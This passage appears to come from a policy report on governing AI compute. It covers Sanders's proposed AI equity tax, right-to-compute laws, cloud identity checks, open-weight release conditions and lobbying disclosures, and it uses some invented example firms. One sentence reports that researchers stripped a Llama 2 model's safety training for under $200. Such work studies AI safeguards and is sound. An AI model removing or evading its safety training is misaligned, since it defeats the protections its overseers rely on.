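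The 50% is the government's holding after the tax. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. An investor who owned 20% would then own 10%. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government. The government would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would then have 30%.

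The tax would reach much further than OpenAI and Anthropic. A company would owe it if it had more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from any of these activities:

- AI data centres, including any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks
- chips, computers and networking equipment for such sites or for large-scale AI
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations
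- advanced robotics

The plan would cover Oracle and CoreWeave as owners of compute, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) adds Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo. The plan would also cover Merrow Labs, the invented developer far behind the frontier, with its $300 million of revenue in 2026. This breadth explains why two estimates of the fund's value differ. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the plan, counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and a separate company for Google's Gemini, and estimates over $1 trillion. Sanders's office estimates $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion. Half of Nvidia alone would account for more than $2 trillion of the fund.

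Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Compute and models both count as AI, so SpaceXAI could keep its models and Colossus 2 together if it separated its rocket business. The drafting also needs work, because the bill bans any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that might bar ordinary investment funds from owning the other half of the shares.

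### How much control the stake would give over compute

The commission that votes the government's shares would also choose as many directors as the shares entitled it to. With exactly half the votes, it could block a merger or a change to the company's charter, but it could not force anything through. A company that underpaid the tax would have to raise the government's stake to 60%, the only case in which the public would have outright control.

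The bill contains no rule about who gets compute. If Anthropic asked to rent another 100,000 chips at Colossus 2 and SpaceXAI's managers refused, Anthropic could only hope that the commission's directors would raise the matter. If the other directors disagreed and the board split evenly, the refusal would stand.

The commission's directors would have some reason to help. The bill requires them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and protects them from lawsuits when those goals conflict with profit. But it also forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. If the commission pressed Amazon, Microsoft and Google to adopt the same access policy for their chips, any of them could argue that this was illegal coordination.

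The public would also own half of the companies on both sides of many deals. If SpaceXAI raised Anthropic's rent by $1 billion, the fund's share of SpaceXAI's profit would rise by $500 million and its share of Anthropic's would fall by the same amount. Because the commission would have no financial reason to care about the rent, it might treat both companies fairly, but as an owner it would also have little to gain from competition between them.

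The bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter. It would also require businesses that spent more than about $30 million a year on AI equipment or services to report their suppliers to the Treasury. These reports could supply some of the missing data on the compute market. However, the definition of AI services covers models but does not clearly include renting chips, and tax returns are normally confidential. To give a compute regulator the data, a drafter would have to add chip rentals to the definition and let the regulator see the returns.

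It is unclear where the cash for dividends would come from. The fund could not be required to sell shares to cover the yearly payout of about $350 billion. If the money came from company dividends, the companies would have to pay private shareholders an equal amount, for a total of $700 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had free cash flow of only $62 billion. Nvidia and others would contribute, but dividends on that scale would leave less money for building data centres. If the commission sold shares instead, the public would gradually lose its votes.

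### Objections from the right

Conservative and libertarian critics object first to taking property. Reason quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calling the bill "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* points out that Norway's oil fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund, which supporters often cite, grew from natural resources the state already controlled, and that neither state seized half of any company. The Hoover Institution draws the same distinction and is unsure whether the plan is legally or politically feasible.

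Courts would have to decide whether a tax payable only in new shares counts as a tax. The companies would surely argue that it takes property without compensation. Sanders's reply, that AI companies took the public's creative work without paying, is a strong moral argument against developers that trained models on that work, but a much weaker one against a company that makes cooling equipment or robots.

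American Action Forum expects the major AI companies to start behaving alike if the government's directors pursue the same goals at each of them, and it doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination. It exaggerates in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The federal law it cites restricts serving on the boards of two competitors. But the concern about weaker competition is reasonable, because no index fund owns half of every company in an industry. American Action Forum also expects companies to use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals.

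### Objections from the left

Nathan Sanders and Schneier share the senator's aims but think the stake would undermine those aims. A government that profits when Nvidia's value rises will want Nvidia to sell more chips and will be slower to regulate it. They argue that Norway's holdings in oil companies have discouraged it from acting on climate change, and that American public pension funds also put returns ahead of the public interest. Nolan argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that voters who receive a cheque from the fund would also begin to think like investors, even about companies that are automating their jobs.

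The size of the effect depends on the dividend. If a safety law reduced the value of the fund by 10%, the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. That is a small price for a law that prevents a catastrophe, but the law's opponents could run effective advertisements about the loss.

The World Socialist Web Site (2026) argues that a state holding half the shares would have to prop up the companies' valuations if the boom ended. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. The government would indeed lose no money it had invested, but households would lose part of an income they had come to expect.

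The economist Dean Baker has the opposite worry, that public ownership would give a president such as Donald Trump too much power over the companies. The People's Policy Project replies that Trump has forced private companies to do what he wants without owning them, and has made little use of his power over state enterprises such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and Amtrak. It is also suspicious that critics accuse state owners of regulating both too little and too much. It argues that what a state owner does depends on the goals of the officials in charge, and that ownership lets them act in weeks where a new rule might take years.

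That reply works better against Baker than against Nathan Sanders and Schneier. Trump's restraint with the railways is weak evidence of how a president would treat companies worth trillions of dollars. And if everything depends on the officials in charge, the bill needs to protect them strongly. It does include some protections. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, no more than four could belong to one party, and none could work for an AI company for five years after leaving. Even so, one party could hold a majority of the commission and so control half the votes in most of the AI industry.

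Roll Call judged in June 2026 that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. A milder version has support in the White House. According to Fortune (2026), officials have discussed having AI companies hand over shares voluntarily and using the returns for public purposes, such as dividends for households. A voluntary stake would avoid the legal fight over seizure, but the companies are likely to want something in return. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect this is why some AI executives like the idea.

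They would pursue the two aims separately, taxing the companies to share the wealth and building public AI models to give people an alternative. This is the more convincing plan for control over compute. They favour a tax on data centres' energy use, which could pay for a public cluster whose operator decides directly who gets time on it.

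## Answering the objections of open-access advocates

Whoever allocates time on a public cluster decides who goes without, and a licensing agency can stop a developer from training a model. Many people who distrust the big AI companies also distrust this power. They call for open access but mean at least three different things by it, so a law that satisfies one group can disappoint another.

### Open weights, cheap compute and freedom from permission

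Supporters of open-weight models want developers to remain free to publish them and users to remain free to alter them. Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known business case in a public letter in July 2024. He argued that a company with its own copy of a model can keep its data private, and that no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. Windsurf, for example, would not have depended on Anthropic for access to Claude if it had held a copy of the model.

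Other advocates mainly want affordable compute for people outside the large companies. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for publicly run AI, argues that the cost of computing power and data has already made leading universities second-tier players. It wants public investment in both so small businesses and community groups can build AI too.

A third group wants to compute without asking permission. Barkley and Chinault argue in *Right to Compute Explained* that lawful computing should be "presumed free" and that the government should have to justify any restriction. They work for the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology. Their examples of infringement include a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server and a start-up that must get a vague licence before releasing software.

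The last two groups can easily end up on opposite sides. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of state legislators that businesses can also support, drafts model bills for states to copy. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) describes an ALEC bill that would forbid states to single out AI for tax, including by taxing the computing power used to train or run it. A state with that law could not pay for a public cluster by taxing private ones. Even the tax on data centres' energy use that Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour might be open to challenge.

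### Fixed costs and delay

The economic objection is that rules on compute may protect the companies they target. Morabito warns that broad AI regulation raises the barrier to entry, and that mandatory risk assessments could drive out smaller challengers to the big technology companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) adds that higher compliance costs would widen the gap between people with advanced AI tools and people without them. The Public AI Network, which wants far more government involvement, also lists compliance among the high costs that concentrate the industry.

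Suppose a licence, a yearly audit and the staff to handle them cost $3 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 2% of 2026 revenue for Merrow Labs, the fictional developer from the threshold examples, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

There is some evidence that regulation can increase market concentration. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

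Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If Merrow had to wait 90 days for approval with its 50,000 chips idle, it would lose $270 million of computing time at $2.50 per chip-hour, almost twice its annual revenue. Google could use its chips for something else while it waited. A licensing law therefore needs a short deadline, after which the applicant can go ahead unless the regulator has objected.

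The objection is much weaker against duties on the owners of compute. A nondiscrimination duty places no burden on Merrow while it has no customers, and helps it if it ever needs to rent compute. Thresholds can also spare small users of very large models. If a hospital downloads a 400-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text, the usual rule of thumb puts the computation at 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, about one forty-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. The hospital would not become a frontier developer even if the original model had crossed the threshold, because it did not use that much computing power itself.

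Barkley and Chinault accept that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, was aimed at the largest developers, but think it would have set a precedent for regulating smaller ones. Their concern is reasonable, because a fixed threshold covers more companies every year even if legislators never change it. But at the example rate of $2.37 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $165 million. Spending $3 million on compliance would add less than 2% to that, so at this scale the cost of chips is a much bigger barrier than the cost of compliance.

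### The power to refuse

Governments have used control of a scarce input against their critics. From 1935 a Mexican state company, PIPSA, dominated the supply of newsprint, and it could deliver paper late to a newspaper that annoyed the government or withdraw its credit. India rationed imported newsprint and in 1972 limited newspapers to ten pages, until its Supreme Court struck the policy down as a violation of press freedom. A government that allocated most of a country's compute could similarly delay or limit the supply for a rival party's software, a newspaper's research tools or a laboratory that had published embarrassing results.

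This danger is more serious when the applicant can't go elsewhere. A developer refused a licence is shut out of every data centre in the state or country, whereas one refused by a public cluster can still look for chips on the private market, as it would have without the cluster. The Sanders fund would be more worrying than a public cluster because one party could gain influence over nearly all the large private suppliers at once.

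Private owners can already refuse people access, usually without giving reasons. A nondiscrimination duty would reduce that power without giving the government any chips to allocate, which should appeal to anyone who dislikes gatekeepers. Someone would have to enforce the duty, but a court could hear complaints if people did not trust an agency.

American constitutional law gives some protection against political bias in allocating public compute. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a public university that paid for student publications could not refuse to pay for a Christian one because of its viewpoint. A researcher denied time on a state cluster for criticising the governor could make the same argument. Proving that motive would be difficult, because a board that has to reject many good proposals can always give a plausible reason for rejecting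 any one of them.

A lottery would help protect critics. Reviewers would decide only which proposals were good enough, and the winners would be drawn at random from those, as already happens with the British Academy's small research grants. Making small allocations automatic would also protect critics. For large requests, the board should give its reasons and let applicants appeal to someone outside the government.

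### Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company normally knows its customer's name, email address and payment card. Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, would also require the company to confirm that this information is true, find out who is behind a corporate customer, keep the evidence and report certain cases to the government.

The US Commerce Department proposed checks of this kind in January 2024. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have to verify foreign customers and report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The records would include each customer's address, telephone number, payment source and login IP addresses. According to Sandler,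 Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the government could also restrict malicious users' access.

If a customer is a company, the cloud provider would look for the customer's beneficial owners. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines these as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. In a start-up with five equal owners, each would own only 20%, so the check would depend on working out who controls the business.

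The proposal would have required checks on a student in Nairobi renting one chip for a weekend, but not on an American renting 50,000. American customers would still have had to provide some information about themselves, because a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone.

Researchers who favour checks have suggested a narrower test based on scale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes checks for services with enough AI chips to pass a compute threshold. Providers would verify customers of these services and their owners, keep records, and report any customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) likewise limits its scheme to frontier AI.

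Reaching a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, 1% of SB 53's, would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days and cost roughly $1.6 million. That is 35 times as much computing as the 20,000-chip-hour research project in the earlier example, so nearly all academics and hobbyists would be exempt. A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several accounts. But a large training run needs chips that work closely together, so it is difficult to split between companies. Within one company, the ownership records would help link the accounts.

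Some proposals call for collecting much more data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies log every user's access and usage patterns under a verified identity, and that regulators be able to inspect the logs. A researcher studying government censorship would have good reason to avoid such a system. So would a start-up, since the cloud company keeping the log may sell a competing product. Unlike a graduate student, a large developer can negotiate over privacy or buy its own chips.

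A statute could meet most of this objection by requiring cloud companies to check who is paying and how many chips each customer uses, but not what the customer computes. It could also set a date for deleting the records, require a court order before officials see them, and forbid the cloud company to use them in its own products. Ramzanali's bill would already impose that last restriction on customers' private information. A researcher who needs anonymity would still lose something above the threshold, but few people could spend $1.6 million anonymously anyway.

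Export controls are bringing in some checks anyway. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported in February that the government was imposing them case by case, as conditions of licences to export advanced chips. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to close a route around the limits on shipping chips.

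A cloud operator can hardly know whether it needs this licence unless it knows who owns its customers. Opposing a compute statute will therefore not prevent ownership checks, and the statute may be the best opportunity to limit what companies do with the information.

### Right-to-compute laws

Opponents of requiring permission to use compute have begun to write their principle into law. Montana's governor, Greg Gianforte, signed the first "right to compute" act on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

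This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. The interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act gives four examples of interests that qualify:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
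- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres

Other interests can qualify too. The act's definition of computational resources covers almost anything that processes information, from a calculator to Colossus 2. The act binds the state, its counties and its cities, but does not override federal law.

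The legislature softened the safety provision. The bill's original title called for "shutdown capabilities" in AI-controlled infrastructure. The final version requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator can write after starting to use the system.

Several provisions of a compute statute in Montana would face this test. A licence requirement for training large models is plainly a restriction. Structural separation limits who may own computing resources, so it would also have to pass. The owner of a data centre could argue that a duty to serve its rivals restricts its use of its own machines. The state would then have to show that fair access is an interest of the highest order, and that neither antitrust law nor a public cluster would achieve it. A public cluster would not need to pass the test, because it restricts nobody. The test would not affect a federal law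 such as Ramzanali's bill.

The right applies only against the government. It protects Amazon's data centres as fully as a family's home server, but doesn't entitle a start-up to use either. It doesn't help someone whose main problem is that no cloud company will rent them chips.

The act is also weaker than its language suggests. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass a specific exception, and it protects only "lawful" purposes, which the legislature defines. It will probably constrain agencies and local governments most. The Montana Code Annotated places it, under the title *Right to compute* (2025), in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property.

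Republican Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the act with help from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. The institute's policy director said the act would help make the state a leading destination for AI and data-centre investment, according to Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*. Schmauch's *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law* summarises the Senate Republicans' argument as "Computation is speech". ALEC then produced a model bill, which R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes as essentially identical to Montana's law.

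Three other states took up the idea, with less success:

- New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, then passed a statute in March 2026 after a committee supported it 15 to 0. The Senate sent it to interim study in May, as the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) records, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.
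- Ohio's bill got through committee, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*.
- South Carolina's bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* binds state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature. A city that wanted to restrict a data centre would have to meet the Act's test. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* praises a right to compute because it makes a state legislature weigh the burdens it imposes, but Ohio's legislators would remain free to pass any compute law.

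Business groups have been prominent supporters. Witness lists from the Ohio House of Representatives show the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and several free-market groups in favour, and one opponent, the Alliance for the Great Lakes. In New Hampshire, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, wrote in support. The claim that regulation protects the largest companies is hard to reconcile with their own association asking for less of it, although these companies may dislike most rules and still welcome the few that keep rivals out.

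### Why openness needs machines

A published model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. At one byte per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it could run the model. At $2.37 per chip-hour, running that server all year would cost about $166,000. A hospital could pay this, but most students and small charities could not. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take 25 million chip-hours and cost about $59 million.

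The Public AI Network argues that openness and public provision belong together. It thinks terms such as "open source AI" leave out too much about who controls and pays for development, and that companies have started using them for their own purposes. Its version of public AI would be available free or at cost, with lasting funding and protection against anyone taking the results private.

It also argues that regulation alone is unlikely to be enough, because rules let a society slow AI development but not direct it, and companies sometimes leave a regulated market instead of complying. It cites Meta's 2024 decision not to release a new Llama model in the European Union. Llama was an open-weight model, so people who rely on open models lost out.

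Public funding is less permanent than the network hopes, as CalCompute and Britain's shelved projects show. But this is a reason to combine public compute with published weights. People can go on using a model's published weights after a government stops paying for it, and a public cluster can train another model if a company stops publishing its own. Swiss universities combined the two approaches with Apertus, a model they trained on a public supercomputer and whose weights they released.

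### A request to train a powerful open-weight model

The two aims are hardest to reconcile with safety when, for example, a group of universities asks to use a public cluster to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and publish the weights. On a cluster with 24,000 chips, as many as JUPITER has, the run would occupy the whole machine for 43 days, cost about $52 million at the public rate of $2.08 per chip-hour, and displace 1,250 projects of 20,000 chip-hours each.

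The model would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about one twenty-sixth of GPT-6 Astra's total. That is below SB 53's threshold, so California's frontier rules would not help the board. But it is above the European Union's threshold, and an open-source model of this size normally loses the exemption that smaller ones have there.

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people run. Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one chip and less than $200. But publication also lets outside researchers find flaws that a company might miss or conceal, and it frees users from depending on a single supplier.

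The board could attach several conditions to its approval.

| Condition | Open-access advocates | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the code, data sources and training records with the weights | Welcome, since weights alone do not let others reproduce or audit the model | Useful for audits, but could help someone build a more dangerous version |
| Remove detailed weapons-related material from the training data | Acceptable if the list is short and public | Harder to undo than trained refusals, though a skilled user could put the material back |
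| Test for dangerous abilities during and after training, including after attempts to strip the safeguards | Acceptable if the limits are fixed in advance | Essential, but tests can miss abilities that users discover later |
| Offer the model online for 90 days before publishing the weights | Tolerable if publication is the default | Valuable, though 90 days may be too short |
| Require users to accept a licence that bans harmful uses | An unwelcome limit, and open to abuse by the licensor | Nearly worthless against criminals who already have a copy |
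| Keep the weights on the public cluster for good | Defeats the purpose | The safest choice for a model that fails its tests |

The tests and the 90-day delay are the most promising conditions, because they produce evidence before the irreversible step. The delay would use fairly little compute, since serving trial users on 400 chips for 90 days would take 864,000 chip-hours, 3.5% of what the training needs. The user licence looks like the weakest condition, since it would burden honest users and hardly anyone else.

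The board should agree on the limits with the universities before training starts. Once it has spent $52 million, it will be under pressure to publish whatever comes out, and the universities could fairly complain about a rule introduced that late. The board should also compare the model with what anyone can already download. If equally capable open-weight models exist, publishing another adds little danger, and refusing would deprive researchers of a well-documented one. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency used this comparison when it advised against restricting open weights for now.

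A separate body of technical experts should judge the test results, so that the officials who allocate computing time cannot invent a danger to block a group they dislike. If the model exceeded an agreed limit, the universities could still study it on the cluster, and the board would publish its reasons for withholding the weights, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Some open-access advocates would still object, because the government would be deciding what researchers may share. Some safety advocates would object to publishing even a model that passed, because nobody can recall published weights if the tests were wrong.

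## Tracing how AI developers try to shape the rules

AI companies will have told the drafters what they want long before a legislature decides which computing clusters must serve their owners' rivals, or a board sets limits on open-weight models. In the United States, outsiders can learn from public records who lobbied, roughly what the lobbying cost and which bills it covered, but seldom what the company asked for.

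### What the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers

The main federal law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). It defines a lobbyist as someone a client pays to make more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company with lobbyists on its staff must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Both must file an LD-2 report within 20 days of the end of each quarter and a separate report on political contributions twice a year.

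The 20% rule can leave out a company's most persuasive advocate. If a chief executive works 600 hours in a quarter and spends 100 of them meeting senators and preparing for the meetings, that is only 17% of her time, so the rule does not count her as a lobbyist. The company should include the cost of those hours in its lobbying total, but her name will not appear.

The law covers only contacts with members of Congress and their staff, the White House, and senior or politically appointed agency officials. It excludes most career civil servants, so a lobbyist can discuss testing standards with a career scientist at NIST, the standards agency, without making a lobbying contact.

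The law also exempts testimony at a hearing, comments on a proposed rule, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Testimony and comments are normally public, but answers to requests usually are not. If a congressional office asked a company for a draft bill, the company could argue that the draft is such an answer.

### One LD-2 report, field by field

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June shows what the form can reveal. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, signed it on 20 July.

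The first important field is the amount, which the company estimates in good faith and rounds to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The report gives only one total for all issues. Nothing in it suggests that Anthropic divided its effort equally, which would come to about $80,000 for each of the 25 entries on its longest list of issues.

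The report then sorts the lobbying by subject, with a page for each. Anthropic used seven subject codes: computers, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. The pages for computers and science list the same 25 issues, so a researcher who added up entries across pages would count those issues twice.

The list of specific issues is the most informative part. The law requires bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", and Anthropic gave them for 12 bills. These include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, and the GUARD Act. The company also named the annual defence bill and the federal budget. Nine entries are much vaguer, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

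The list does not include the bill Senator Sanders introduced in June to take half of the largest AI companies, or the discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan AI safety bill that two House members floated the same month. Anthropic may not have lobbied on either, or its lobbyists may have discussed them under the general heading of AI legislation.

Anthropic reported that its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments about defence matters. For health, energy and consumer safety, it listed only Congress. The defence page includes military procurement and the company's acceptable use policy, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon, but does not list the Pentagon as a body contacted. The list covers contacts by lobbyists, so it would not include talks involving only executives or trial lawyers.

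The last field names seven lobbyists and leaves the space for each one's previous government posts blank. The blanks are weak evidence that the lobbyists held no such posts, because filers generally give this information when they first list a lobbyist. Researching the names can reveal posts that a filing omits. For example, Legis1, which analyses lobbying records, found that OpenAI's four in-house lobbyists in late 2025 included a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham.

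### What the form leaves out

The most serious omission from lobbying reports is the company's position. Anthropic has supported tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia has opposed them. A report listing the Chip Security Act would look the same whether the company wanted the bill passed, defeated or rewritten.

The form also has no field for proposed text, so a company that sends a committee a complete bill need only mention the subject in its LD-2 report. The form does not list the members or staff whom the lobbyists met, so "U.S. Senate" could mean one junior aide or the chair of every relevant committee.

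Anthropic's report is fairly detailed by the industry's standards. The computer-industry entry on OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* for the last quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026) reads in full: "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Amazon's form for the same quarter, which the Senate also publishes, is 24 pages long and reports $4.59 million.

Outside firms' reports can be just as vague. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier examines a report on $60,000 that Microsoft paid a Washington firm in late 2024. A single entry combines AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. The three lobbyists' careers are easy to find online, but readers cannot tell which subject mattered most. Keyword searches are also unreliable because "safety" may refer to child protection or to dangerous AI, and "preemption" often refers to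 banking law.

Funders of AI safety work use the same loose rules. According to Legis1, Open Philanthropy Action Fund, part of a network that pays for such work, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026. Each showed $110,000 paid to the same lobbying firm, and neither listed a subject.

### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union combines a register of lobbyists with records of their meetings. Companies that join its Transparency Register report their yearly lobbying costs within a band, the number of people who lobby for them and the laws that interest them. Lobbyists must register before they can meet senior officials at the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Those officials publish the date, subject and participants of each meeting. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the member in charge of a bill must provide a simple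 legislative footprint, which lists the organisations that contributed to the report on the bill.

This makes it much easier to find out who met whom. But a yearly spending band is harder to link to a particular bill than a quarterly figure, and the register does not record the text a company proposed.

European access-to-documents law sometimes reveals what AI developers ask of officials. In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper it had obtained this way, in which OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. The version of the AI Act that Parliament approved that month did not treat them as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so the paper shows what OpenAI asked for but not that OpenAI caused the result.

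California requires quarterly reports from lobbyists, lobbying firms and the companies that employ them. The reports cover payments, bill numbers and state agencies. Attempts to persuade the governor to sign or veto a bill count as lobbying. The state does not ask filers for their position on a bill either. However, legislative committees publish analyses that usually list a bill's registered supporters and opponents, so a researcher can often find the position there.

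| Information | US federal LD-2 report | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | One quarterly total, rounded | Yearly band | Quarterly payments |
| Subject | Issues and, where practicable, bills | Laws and policies of interest | Bills and agencies |
| Officials met | Only the chamber or agency | Many meetings, from officials' own records | Only the legislature or agency |
| Position | No | Not in the register | Not on the form, but often in committee analyses |
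| Proposed text | No | Sometimes, through document requests | Not on the form |

### How much the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

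The largest technology companies still spend more individually. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta led them again in the third quarter. The table compares the second quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025. The earlier figures for the four large companies come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and those for Anthropic come from a list of filings from Legilist.

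| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8m | $6.0m |
| Amazon | $4.4m | $4.4m |
| Google | $3.6m | $3.6m |
| Microsoft | $2.0m | $2.7m |
| Anthropic | $1.0m | nearly $2.0m |

Most of the largest tech companies were already spending heavily on lobbying, and their spending has barely changed. But Microsoft's grew by about a third and Anthropic's nearly doubled. OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $560,000 a year before, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The totals for Meta and Amazon include lobbying on privacy, taxes, trade and other issues, so they overstate what those companies spend on AI lobbying.

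Different counts of the same filings often disagree. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington*, an Albanian news report, gives nearly $6 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together in the third quarter, while POGO gives $7.5 million. For July to September 2025, Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million for Anthropic, but the company reported $1.01 million. Some counts probably add the fees that outside firms report. A company's own total should already include those fees, so these counts may include the same money twice. Amended reports can also cause errors. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and then corrected it to $920,000, and both entries appear in the record.

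Estimates for the whole industry are less reliable. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the final quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. But *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record Bloomberg Government reported for the final quarter. The two estimates must be based on different methods, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

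Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing fees among subjects. More than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. In 2023 the number was 2,136. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* gives a 2023 total of 3,410, but that figure counts a person once for each client, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 figure. The same study found that 85% of the 3,410 represented corporate interests but only 20% worked for technology clients, as banks, carmakers, hospitals and insurers also lobby on AI.

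The six companies that Fortune (2026) examined, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, had 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Some smaller organisations can hardly afford one, but lobbying costs these companies little compared with what they have at stake. At $2 million a quarter, Anthropic would spend $8 million a year on lobbying, while a 1% change in its $15 billion rent for the Colossus sites would be worth $150 million, about 19 times as much.

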